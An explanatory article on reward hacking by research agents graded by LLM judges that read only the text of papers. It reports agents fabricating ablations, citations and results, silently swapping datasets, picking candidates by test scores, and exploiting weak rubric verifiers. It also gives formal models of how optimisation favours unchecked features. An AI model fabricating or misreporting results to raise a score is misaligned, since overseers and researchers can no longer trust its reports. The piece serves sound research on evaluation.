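# Reward hacking when judges check only the surface of research outputs

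## How research outputs are judged and what a judge can see

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score its developers use to train or select it without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. In automated research, the score usually comes from an LLM judge, a language model that reads an output and returns a number or a verdict. If the judge assesses only how a paper reads, a paper with fabricated references and results can score as well as a sound one. The judge's ability to tell them apart depends largely on what it can access besides the text.

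### What research agents produce

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as searching the literature, coding, running experiments and writing the paper. Some stop at an idea or a plan for experiments that nobody has run yet. Others write reports, or full papers with accompanying code.

The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university partners, automates research from idea to written paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system generates ideas, discards those too close to existing work, runs the experiments and then fills in a blank conference template section by section. To find citations, it queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, over 20 rounds. Human reviewers scored one of the three papers that the team submitted to a machine-learning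 workshop above the average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions.

The judge at the end of the pipeline is an Automated Reviewer. It reads the finished paper, follows the review guidelines of NeurIPS (a leading machine-learning conference), and returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, along with a decision to accept or reject. The team built it to assess papers at scale, then used its scores to compare versions of the system.

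### Where the score exerts pressure

A score does little harm while nobody acts on it. In reinforcement learning, developers use it to change the model itself. The model in training is called the policy: a rule that turns a prompt into outputs with certain probabilities. Training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model this way to write research plans. Another model extracted a research goal from each of several thousand published papers, together with a rubric, meaning a list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. A frozen copy of the original model then graded each new plan by the share of rubric items it satisfied. The training did real good, since human experts preferred the new plans for 70% of the machine-learning goals. But in early experiments the plans also grew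 much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to touch a rubric item and because LLM judges tend to favour length anyway. The team had to impose a length limit. (In debate training, a variant, a critic argues against the output before the judge decides, and the verdict rewards one side or the other.)

In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, without changing the model. Each extra draw is another chance for an output to score well for the wrong reason. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the selection step inside two open-source research agents. They offered each system five candidate projects, ranked by performance on training and validation data, and then inverted the test results so that the weakest candidate had the best test score. Good practice is to keep test results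 out of selection, because picking the best of many tries inflates the reported figure. The second version of The AI Scientist never picked the weakest candidate before the inversion, but did so in 49% of 200 trials afterwards.

Revision is the most familiar case because human authors go through it too. A reviewer comments on a draft, the agent rewrites it, and the reviewer scores the new version. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe building a system that extends an existing paper. When the AI reviewer criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data did not solve the problem. A well-structured summary of the real results helped more, though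 some fabrication remained.

Revision can also be combined with selection. *AppliedScientist* (2026) puts each draft through five rounds of AI review and tracks the paper from its first to its highest-scoring version. *ScientistTwo* (2026) gives the agent an honest way to answer its simulated reviewers, by running supplementary experiments, and separately audits whether the claimed results reproduce.

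### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score that the system actually optimises in its place. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average amount of each that a policy $\pi$ earns. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

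$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it can never prefer a result that the owner likes less. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any one detail left in. A judge of research that leaves out whether the results are true does not meet this condition, because truth matters much more than the template or the length of the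 bibliography.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random) are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Calling a judge hackable under this definition therefore does not distinguish it from other judges. It means that some harmful change exists, but training may not find it.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat the judge's score as the proxy reward when training against rubrics. They call it hacking when optimisation raises the part of the score that comes from the judge's biases, such as a preference for a certain format or for self-praise, while true quality falls or stays the same. Including the second case makes sense for research outputs, because a paper can gain ten spurious references without its experiments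 getting any worse. They also note that true quality is usually unobservable. One therefore can't tell from a rising score alone whether the papers are improving.

The proxy can still be a reasonable choice at the outset. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, before optimisation starts. Optimisation can then break the correlation. For example, a long bibliography probably correlates with careful reading in papers that people wrote for other people, but it may no longer do so once the bibliography itself is rewarded.

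### Surface checks, correctness checks and a four-line judge

A surface check tests only the text, so a paper can pass it whether or not its claims are true. The result of a correctness check depends on something outside the text, such as the cited source, the code, the data or a proof. If a paper could be false in the respect that matters and still pass a test, that test is a surface check.

The GRIM test, an older tool mentioned in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), flags averages that are impossible given the sample size. For instance, ten people answering in whole numbers cannot average 3.47. The test catches careless fabrication, but an invented average of 3.4 would pass, so GRIM is still a surface check.

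Now take a judge that reads a machine-learning paper and gives one point for each of these lines:

- The paper follows the conference template.
- It has at least 20 references.
- It states a novel contribution.
- It reports a gain over a baseline, an existing method that serves as the comparison.

All of these sound reasonable, and a false paper can collect every point.

**The template** is no evidence that a result is real, because an agent that starts from a blank template, as The AI Scientist does, will format an invented result exactly as it formats a real one.

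**The reference line** counts entries, so twenty fabricated citations satisfy it. Fabricated citations refer to works that do not exist, including real titles listed with another work's authors. Naboulsi (2026) notes in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check. Misgrounded citations, which point to real works that do not support the claim, also satisfy the line. Miyai and colleagues met both problems. During revision, their agent sometimes added papers that do not exist. After the team stopped this, the agent still cited real papers in irrelevant contexts, having seen little more than their abstracts.

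The novelty line is a presence-based criterion, meaning that an output meets it by containing a given statement. A sentence claiming that the method is the first of its kind earns the point, even if the claim is false because someone published the same method five years earlier.

**The gain** is reported as two numbers, with the better one credited to the new method. An agent can invent these numbers, but it can also mislead without doing so. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% of the test labels at random, so no method could properly score above about 80% accuracy. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in two runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a subsample or with a synthetic dataset of its own. Its finished papers sometimes did not disclose such replacements, so a reader would see a large improvement over the baseline and no sign that the two figures came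 from different data.

Four points for such a paper would be a false-positive reward, a high score for an output that a correctness check would reject.

### What the judge can look at

A judge that sees only a paper's text can check whether its parts agree with each other and with the judge's own general knowledge, which reveals very little. Luo and colleagues asked an LLM to detect four methodological faults, such as leakage of test data into training, in agent-written projects, half of which contained the fault. Given only the paper, the LLM was right 51% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers accepted entirely fabricated papers at high rates, and that some recommended acceptance despite raising integrity concerns.

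With web search, a judge can look for each cited work, open it, and search for earlier versions of the supposedly novel method. But search also introduces errors. Naboulsi used a judge with live web lookups, and when its searches degraded during data collection, the judge failed to confirm works that do exist, which made fabrication look more common than it was. Search also can't verify the gain over the baseline, because the only record of a new experiment is on the machine that ran it.

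Code and logs supply that record. When Luo and colleagues gave their LLM auditor both, its accuracy rose from 51% to 74%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. The team planted some of the faults by hand, so faults that arise naturally may be harder or easier to find. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the same kind of access to 135 follow-up papers. Nine research agents had written them on 15 open problems, most of which came from scientists at US national laboratories. The papers looked like plausible follow-ups, yet 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own logs. The count depends on the judge, since twice as many passed when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a different model and setup.

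The most demanding arrangement lets the judge rerun the work. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the work behind each of five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers. The reviewer's main objections were to how the drafts interpreted those numbers. In the worst case, control runs with scrambled inputs had produced changes as large as those from the real inputs, but the abstract still presented the improvement.

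Rerunning a flawed experiment also repeats its flaws. Miyai and colleagues describe code for a task in which a model must distinguish familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. Their agent normalised its scores within each batch of images, and since every batch was either all familiar or all unfamiliar, the batch statistics revealed part of the answer. A second run would reproduce the gain, and only someone who knows the field and reads the code would see that it is worthless.

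### Why so many judges read only the text

Part of the reason is that running experiments takes time and money. A revision run of *AppliedScientist* takes about nine hours on one graphics processor and costs about \$65 per paper. Most of that money goes to the agent's work on the experiments, and very little to the reviews. Goel and colleagues had 6,872 research goals in their machine-learning training set. At nine hours each, carrying out one plan per goal would take about 62,000 processor-hours, and reinforcement learning compares several plans for each goal. In medicine, as they point out, carrying out the plans may be infeasible at any price, and testing flawed plans from early in training would raise ethical problems.

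The objection that checking takes too long is much weaker when the judge only has to read the code and logs of work an agent has already run. The papers in *Into the Unknown* took about 14 hours each to produce and, on average, less than half an hour to judge. Half an hour seems short for a finished paper, though it is long for a plan that a model writes in a minute or two. Judges of finished papers often can't check the code and logs because they never receive them. Luo and colleagues note that journals and conferences focus on the manuscript and only sometimes look at the code.

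The other obstacle is that judges have no answer key for a question that nobody has answered yet, whereas they can mark a mathematics exercise against the known solution. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about research plans. The usual substitute is a rubric, but they warn that a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question when a developer draws the question and the rubric from the same passage of a paper.

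### Neither plain error nor deception

A system can reward hack without meaning to deceive anyone. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing how two rewards order the same policies, regardless of intent. Naboulsi explicitly makes no claim of strategic deception. The logs also contain little evidence of deliberate cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the verdicts on the *Into the Unknown* papers criterion by criterion and labelled 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's own files, attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. The verdicts almost never flagged overt cheating, such as hard-coded results.

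A false result in a single paper may be plain error. An agent that copies a number from the wrong row will sometimes make its method look better and sometimes worse. But when a judge ranks the papers and keeps the highest-ranked, the flattering mistakes survive and the others are discarded. A mistake becomes part of reward hacking when it is kept because it raises the score, and one false paper can't show whether that happened. The evidence has to come from many outputs, or from the course of a training run, in which the score rises and the quality does not.

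Not every research agent drifts towards flattering results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects and found no sign that they hid or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time before the final draft.

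## Why optimisation gathers on the parts nobody checks

A false paper can score as well as a sound one only if part of the score comes from something other than quality. For training against rubrics, Wang and colleagues write the judge's score for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a sum of three terms:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, the bias term $B$ is what the judge's biases add or subtract, and $\epsilon$ is noise. When a judge sees only the text of a paper, $B$ also includes the credit the judge gives a false claim because it looks true. If a paper's true quality is 0.2 because its main result is unsupported, and the judge scores it 0.8, then $B$ is 0.6.

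Training and selection use only the sum, so a rise of 0.1 in $B$ counts as much as a rise of 0.1 in true quality. The two rarely take the same effort. An agent can add a bold claim in one sentence, whereas a better result may take days of experiments.

### What training does to each output

Developers usually don't let training chase the score without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it started. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. For a fixed prompt, the policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

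$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $R$ is the reward (here the judge's score), $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

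$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and moving everything that does not depend on $y$ into a constant, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each output's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

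The constant cancels when one compares two outputs $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\exp\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.1 in the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.2 multiplies them by about 7.4, whether the lead comes from true quality or from $B$. A proper check gives the lead only to outputs that have a feature, but if the judge checks only the wording, outputs that merely claim the feature get the lead too. Those outputs are usually easier to produce, so optimisation gathers on the features that the judge doesn't check properly.

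### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes many papers on the same question. Sixty percent are sound and report a small, real effect, and the judge gives them 0.6. Another 10% are sound and report a strong result, and the judge gives them 0.8. The remaining 30% report a strong result that their data do not support, but the judge also gives them 0.8 because it reads only the text.

Best-of-8 selection, with ties broken at random, picks a modest draft only if all eight are modest, which happens with probability $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%. Otherwise it picks a draft that scores 0.8, and three in four of those are unsupported. Selection therefore raises the unsupported share from 30% to $0.75 \times 0.983$, or about 74%.

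For training, the formula gives the shares at the optimum. The last column changes one thing, letting unsupported papers score 0.9.

| Kind of paper | Starting share | After best-of-8 | KL optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | KL optimum if unsupported papers score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, modest | 60% | 1.7% | 16.9% | 8.1% |
| Sound, strong | 10% | 24.6% | 20.8% | 10.0% |
| Unsupported, strong | 30% | 73.7% | 62.3% | 81.8% |

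Best-of-8 selection raises the judge's average score from 0.68 to 0.80. If unsupported papers have a true quality of 0.2 and the judge scores the others correctly, average true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

This problem comes from the scores rather than the selection step. If a correctness check lowered the score of unsupported papers to their true 0.2, the same best-of-8 selection would return a sound strong paper 57% of the time and an unsupported one almost never. The gap between score and true value limits how much optimisation can gain from $B$, and a check narrows that gap.

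### A judge blind to truth does not favour falsehood

In the example, the judge can't see whether claims are true, so selection doesn't change the ratio of sound to unsupported papers among the strong ones. The agent began with a ratio of 1:3, and it is still 1:3 after selection. The papers that disappeared are the modest ones, which were sound but reported small effects. With this judge, best-of-n can't push the unsupported share above 75%, however many drafts the agent produces.

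The ratio worsens only when false results score higher than true ones or are easier to produce. They can score higher because real data doesn't limit an invented result. If the honest gain is two points, the invented one can be six. In the last column of the table, the ratio is about 1:8, and best-of-8 selection with the same scores would give 94% unsupported papers.

On harder questions, the agent finds fewer real strong results and writes more unsupported ones. Suppose modest papers still make up 60% of the output and score 0.6, but the agent now finds a real strong result only 2% of the time and writes an unsupported one 38% of the time. Best-of-8 then returns an unsupported paper in about 93% of cases, even though the judge has not changed. A judge that seemed acceptable on easy questions may therefore do much worse on difficult ones.

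The ratio is constant at the ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a similar collapse when $\beta$ is small, because a model can learn to repeat one high-scoring output much more easily than it can reproduce the whole ideal distribution. A model that collapses could end up writing almost entirely one kind of strong paper. Since there are three unsupported papers for every sound one at the start, that kind would probably be unsupported.

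### What training finds, and how fast it spreads

The formula also doesn't describe how training reaches the optimum. Wang and colleagues studied this by planting biases in a judge. They added a bonus to the score whenever an output had a chosen feature (particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a rigid format), and trained a four-billion-parameter model using the total as its reward. They did two runs for each of the four biases, one on instruction following and one on health questions.

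Hacking began sooner when the feature a bias rewarded tended to accompany good work. The team measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful outputs show the feature more often than failed ones. On instruction following, hacking began around step 116 for the favoured words, which had an odds ratio of 1.09, and around step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. This is probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good work it accompanies. Strong claims and long bibliographies accompany good papers, so if the pattern carries over to research, hacking that uses them would begin early.

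In two of the eight runs, no hacking appeared. The team suspects the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those settings for the model to discover it, which fits the role of the starting probability in the formula.

Features that were harder to write spread more slowly after they were discovered. Most spread quickly, except the rigid format, which the model could produce on request only 66% of the time, against at least 95% for the others. Its share took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Unsupported claims are very easy to write, so they might spread quickly too. However, this evidence comes from one small model and a handful of planted biases, each of which a second judge could detect with a yes or no.

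### Overlooked falsehood and rewarded falsehood

A direct test of the ratio argument would compare a falsehood that doesn't affect the score with one that raises it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models against two reward models, networks trained on pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score. Neither reward model checked facts.

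Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, was the kind of falsehood the reward failed to penalise. Answers that adopted a wrong suggestion earned roughly the same reward as answers that did not, although a stronger measure of quality scored them much lower. The tendency to follow wrong suggestions persisted through training but did not grow, ending within 0.09 of its starting level in every configuration.

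Fabrication followed a different pattern, rising under one reward model and falling under the other. The team asked about about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. One reward model scored invented details above an honest admission of ignorance, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95%. The other did not favour invented details, and fabrication by policies trained against it fell to 17% and 30%. The fall is more informative than the rise because the starting rates left little room for an increase.

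This was little gain in honesty, however, because policies trained against the second reward model also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how the user could look up the answer. That reward model scored displays of diligence highly, and the policies learned to produce them. The models had one to two billion parameters and answered short questions, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for research papers.

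The experiment also shows that the formula gives the direction of training's effect, but not its size in a real run. The team used $\beta = 0.005$ and measured rewards in standard deviations. At the ideal optimum, a lead of one standard deviation would therefore multiply the odds by $e^{200}$, far more than 600 training steps could achieve. In these runs, measured quality levelled off instead of collapsing, while 41% to 66% of the final gain in reward was not matched by a gain in quality.

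### Effort leaves the task that nobody measures

So far the example has covered only which of the agent's papers survive, taking the papers themselves as given. An older model from economics covers how an agent divides its effort between tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Critics of bonuses based on test scores feared that teachers would neglect higher-order thinking to improve basic skills.

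Write $t_m$ for effort on the measured task and $t_u$ for effort on the unmeasured one. The teacher bears a cost $C(t_m,t_u)$, and the school pays her $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. She therefore maximises $\alpha t_m - C(t_m,t_u)$, plus a fixed wage. Her pay does not depend on $t_u$, but she may enjoy teaching children to think, so she does it up to the point where a little more would begin to cost her something:

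$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_u} = 0.$$

Now the school raises the bonus and she puts in more effort on basic skills. To keep the condition true, she must change the other effort by

$$\frac{dt_u}{dt_m} = -\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}.$$

$C_{uu}$ is positive, and $C_{mu}$ tells how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If it is positive, the tasks compete and every extra unit of test preparation takes something away from thinking. For a teacher who is indifferent to risk, the school's best bonus is

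$$\alpha = B_m - B_u\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}},$$

where $B_m$ and $B_u$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task (they are unrelated to the bias term above). When the unmeasured work is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or even negative.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the extreme case, in which a worker cares how much total effort he makes but not how it is divided between tasks. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he works carefully, and careless work is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put no effort into care. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result assumes that he will do some work without a bonus and will divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks.

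The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. In the usual terms, given in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if effort on one lowers it. With complements, $C_{mu}$ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one.

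When a research agent works on the parts a judge checks, it can either neglect the unchecked parts or improve them too. Processor time and revision rounds are limited, so an agent that spends a round polishing the abstract can't use that round to rerun an experiment. But if a judge asks for the name of the log file behind each number, an agent that looks up the files has done most of the work of comparing the numbers with the logs. This is still a surface check, because an agent could invent the file names.

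Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems and fix the total amount of effort, so more effort on one quality leaves less for the others. They assume the system responds partly to the judge's weights and partly to the designer's real priorities. Suppose the designer values two qualities equally, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division of effort is half and half. If the judge scores only one quality, with the same weight the designer gives it, and the system responds equally to judge and designer, the unscored quality gets 20% of the effort.

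This proof covers only neglect, though their paper presents it as proof that reward hacking is inevitable under any realistic evaluation. In their model, a score on some quality can rise only through real effort on that quality, and nothing corresponds to the bias term $B$. An agent in this model would check its numbers too little but would never fabricate them.

Fabrication requires a way to raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whose school caught her in 1989 after she gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A judge of research papers has to expect both neglect and fabrication.

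### When surface checks are good enough

A surface check works well when honest work is the easiest way to pass it. For a trained policy, the easiest way is the one it is most likely to take at the start of training. Researchers can estimate how likely honest work is by sampling outputs that pass the check and counting how many pass honestly.

Some requirements concern only appearance. A paper that looks as though it follows the conference template does follow it, so the agent has nothing to fake. In other cases the agent already has the true answer. If a judge asks for the number of training examples and a configuration file lists it, copying the number is as easy as inventing one. But if a judge asks for three more ablation studies, each may take hours to run and only a line to make up. The summary of real results that Miyai and colleagues gave their agent made honest reporting easier without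 changing what the reviewer could check.

Honest work can stop being the easiest way to pass a judge without anyone noticing. A developer may test the judge on questions that the agent can answer properly, find that high scores go with good papers, and then use the same judge on questions that the agent can't answer.

How often agents game a task also depends on the type of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that agents, without being told to, gamed 30.5% of open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of tasks that required a built artefact.

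### Right answers by invalid shortcuts

Evidence on difficulty comes from a related case, science problems with known answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how language models reach answers when a benchmark marks only the final answer. Comparing that answer with a reference checks whether it is correct but leaves the derivation unchecked. The team calls it a shortcut when a model replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the product's sixth root and tried nearby primes until the product matched.

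The team's detector found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Part of this rise comes from the mix of models, since the figures for the harder sets include some weaker and older ones. When the team counted only the strongest current version in each model family, the rate still rose, but less steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

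The team checked its detector, a panel of language models, against experts' labels on 300 solutions to the harder problems. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The team therefore treats its rates as lower bounds, which is safer for the high rates than for the low ones because false alarms add up when most solutions are clean. But false alarms can't explain the whole pattern. If the panel had also wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions on the easy problems, the rate there could not have been as low as 2.2%.

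Something besides difficulty affected the shortcut rate. PHYBench, a physics benchmark among the hardest in the study, had a rate of only 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team suggests this is because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula. If so, the rate depends on how hard the shortcut is as well as how hard the honest route is, as we would expect from the argument above.

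The team also tried instructions that forbade shortcuts and allowed a model to say that it could not solve the problem. Under the strictest version, the shortcut rate on the harder problems fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. On competition mathematics, where the models could often solve the problems without shortcuts, one version of the instructions raised the properly derived share from 51.9% to 56.2%.

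None of this shows that training caused the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues conjecture that it did, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing better than giving up, but they ran no training experiment and claim no causal link. Their comparison of successive model versions gave mixed results. Shortcut rates fell from older to newer versions of GPT and Gemini. They also fell from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, but then rose from 20.4% to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. If rewarding final answers does make models take more shortcuts, something else in their development often more than offsets the effect.

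## Writing rubric criteria that test correctness

When a research output has no final answer to compare with a reference, judges usually score it with a rubric. The judge may mark a criterion incorrectly, or the rubric may omit something important. A paper may also fail an essential criterion but make up the lost marks on trivial ones.

### From checklist to reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum: the judge scores each criterion, and the reward adds up the scores multiplied by their weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the company Scale AI, use a version that also allows for penalties. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, negative if it describes a fault, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds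 that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the sample size and 3 for naming the baseline. It also has a line worth −2 for claiming a cause that the study design can't establish, and a report that avoids this error earns 2 points. A report that states the sample size, omits the baseline and makes no causal claim then scores $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$.

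The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt (16 in the Scale AI study), and the judge scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more probable. A rubric criterion that every answer in the group passes therefore provides no training signal.

Rubric lines about truth can have almost no effect on training when the judge reads only the text. For example, the line "reports results that the agent never obtained" appears to penalize fabrication, but such a judge will rarely detect fabrication. Almost every paper, honest or not, therefore gets the same credit for avoiding the fault, and subtracting the average score removes that credit.

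### What a weak verifier lets through

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They did two runs per field, changing only the judge that supplies the reward, which they call the training verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores comes from the marking. The policy never trained on the panel's marks.

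The team then asked how many of the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy were false credits. Every 25 training steps, they marked answers to 300 test questions in each field. Let $N_k = 1$ if the verifier credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k = 1$ if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate, summed over all questions and criteria, is

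$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

A score of 0 means that at least one of the three panel judges accepts each new credit, and a score of 1 means that all three reject every new credit. The measure is conservative because it does not count a criterion as exploitation when the judges disagree.

| | Weak, medical | Weak, science | Strong, medical | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
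| Agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| False credits, as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% | between 15% and 21% | between 19% and 28% |

Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose during training, and the verifier's score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Under the strong verifier, the two scores stayed close together and the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. Larger policies had the same problem. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under the weak verifier again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

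Even with a false-credit rate of 10%, false credits were already a large share of the credits the untrained model received, because by the panel's count it earned only about a quarter of the available medical reward. Anyone choosing a judge should compare its false credits with all the credits it gives, because training reinforces those credits.

The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements run out. A separate test suggests that quality eventually fell. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

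The strong verifier's figures of 15% to 28% are harder to interpret because they may include some of the panel's own mistakes. When the team compared the models with human experts on other answers, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak verifier agreed with the experts less, by roughly three to seven points. The team trained each configuration only once.

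### Three ways to credit a criterion wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the verifier had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below show how each kind could appear in research writing.

In 36.0% of cases, the verifier passed a compound criterion when only part of it was met. For example, a rubric might require "the gain over a tuned baseline, with the variation across random seeds". A paper that reports the gain and names the baseline, but uses only one seed, still gets the point. This happened even though the grading prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing.

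In another 34.6%, the verifier treated something the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it. Suppose the criterion is "explains how the authors kept test data out of model selection", and the paper says only that it follows standard evaluation practice. Standard practice does keep test data out, so the judge fills in the missing explanation and gives credit for it.

The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches. If a criterion requires a comparison "at equal computing cost", a paragraph about the method's efficiency may pass because it is on the right topic. The judge may also accept a related idea, such as overfitting when the criterion is about test set contamination.

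The weak verifier made about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This makes the errors easier to guard against, because a rubric writer can expect the same kinds from a better judge. Listing the gain, the baseline and the number of seeds as separate criteria leaves less room for partial credit. Requiring a specific value leaves less room for inference than asking whether the paper "addresses" something. Neither change helps the judge determine whether the value is true.

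### A correctly marked rubric can still reward worse answers

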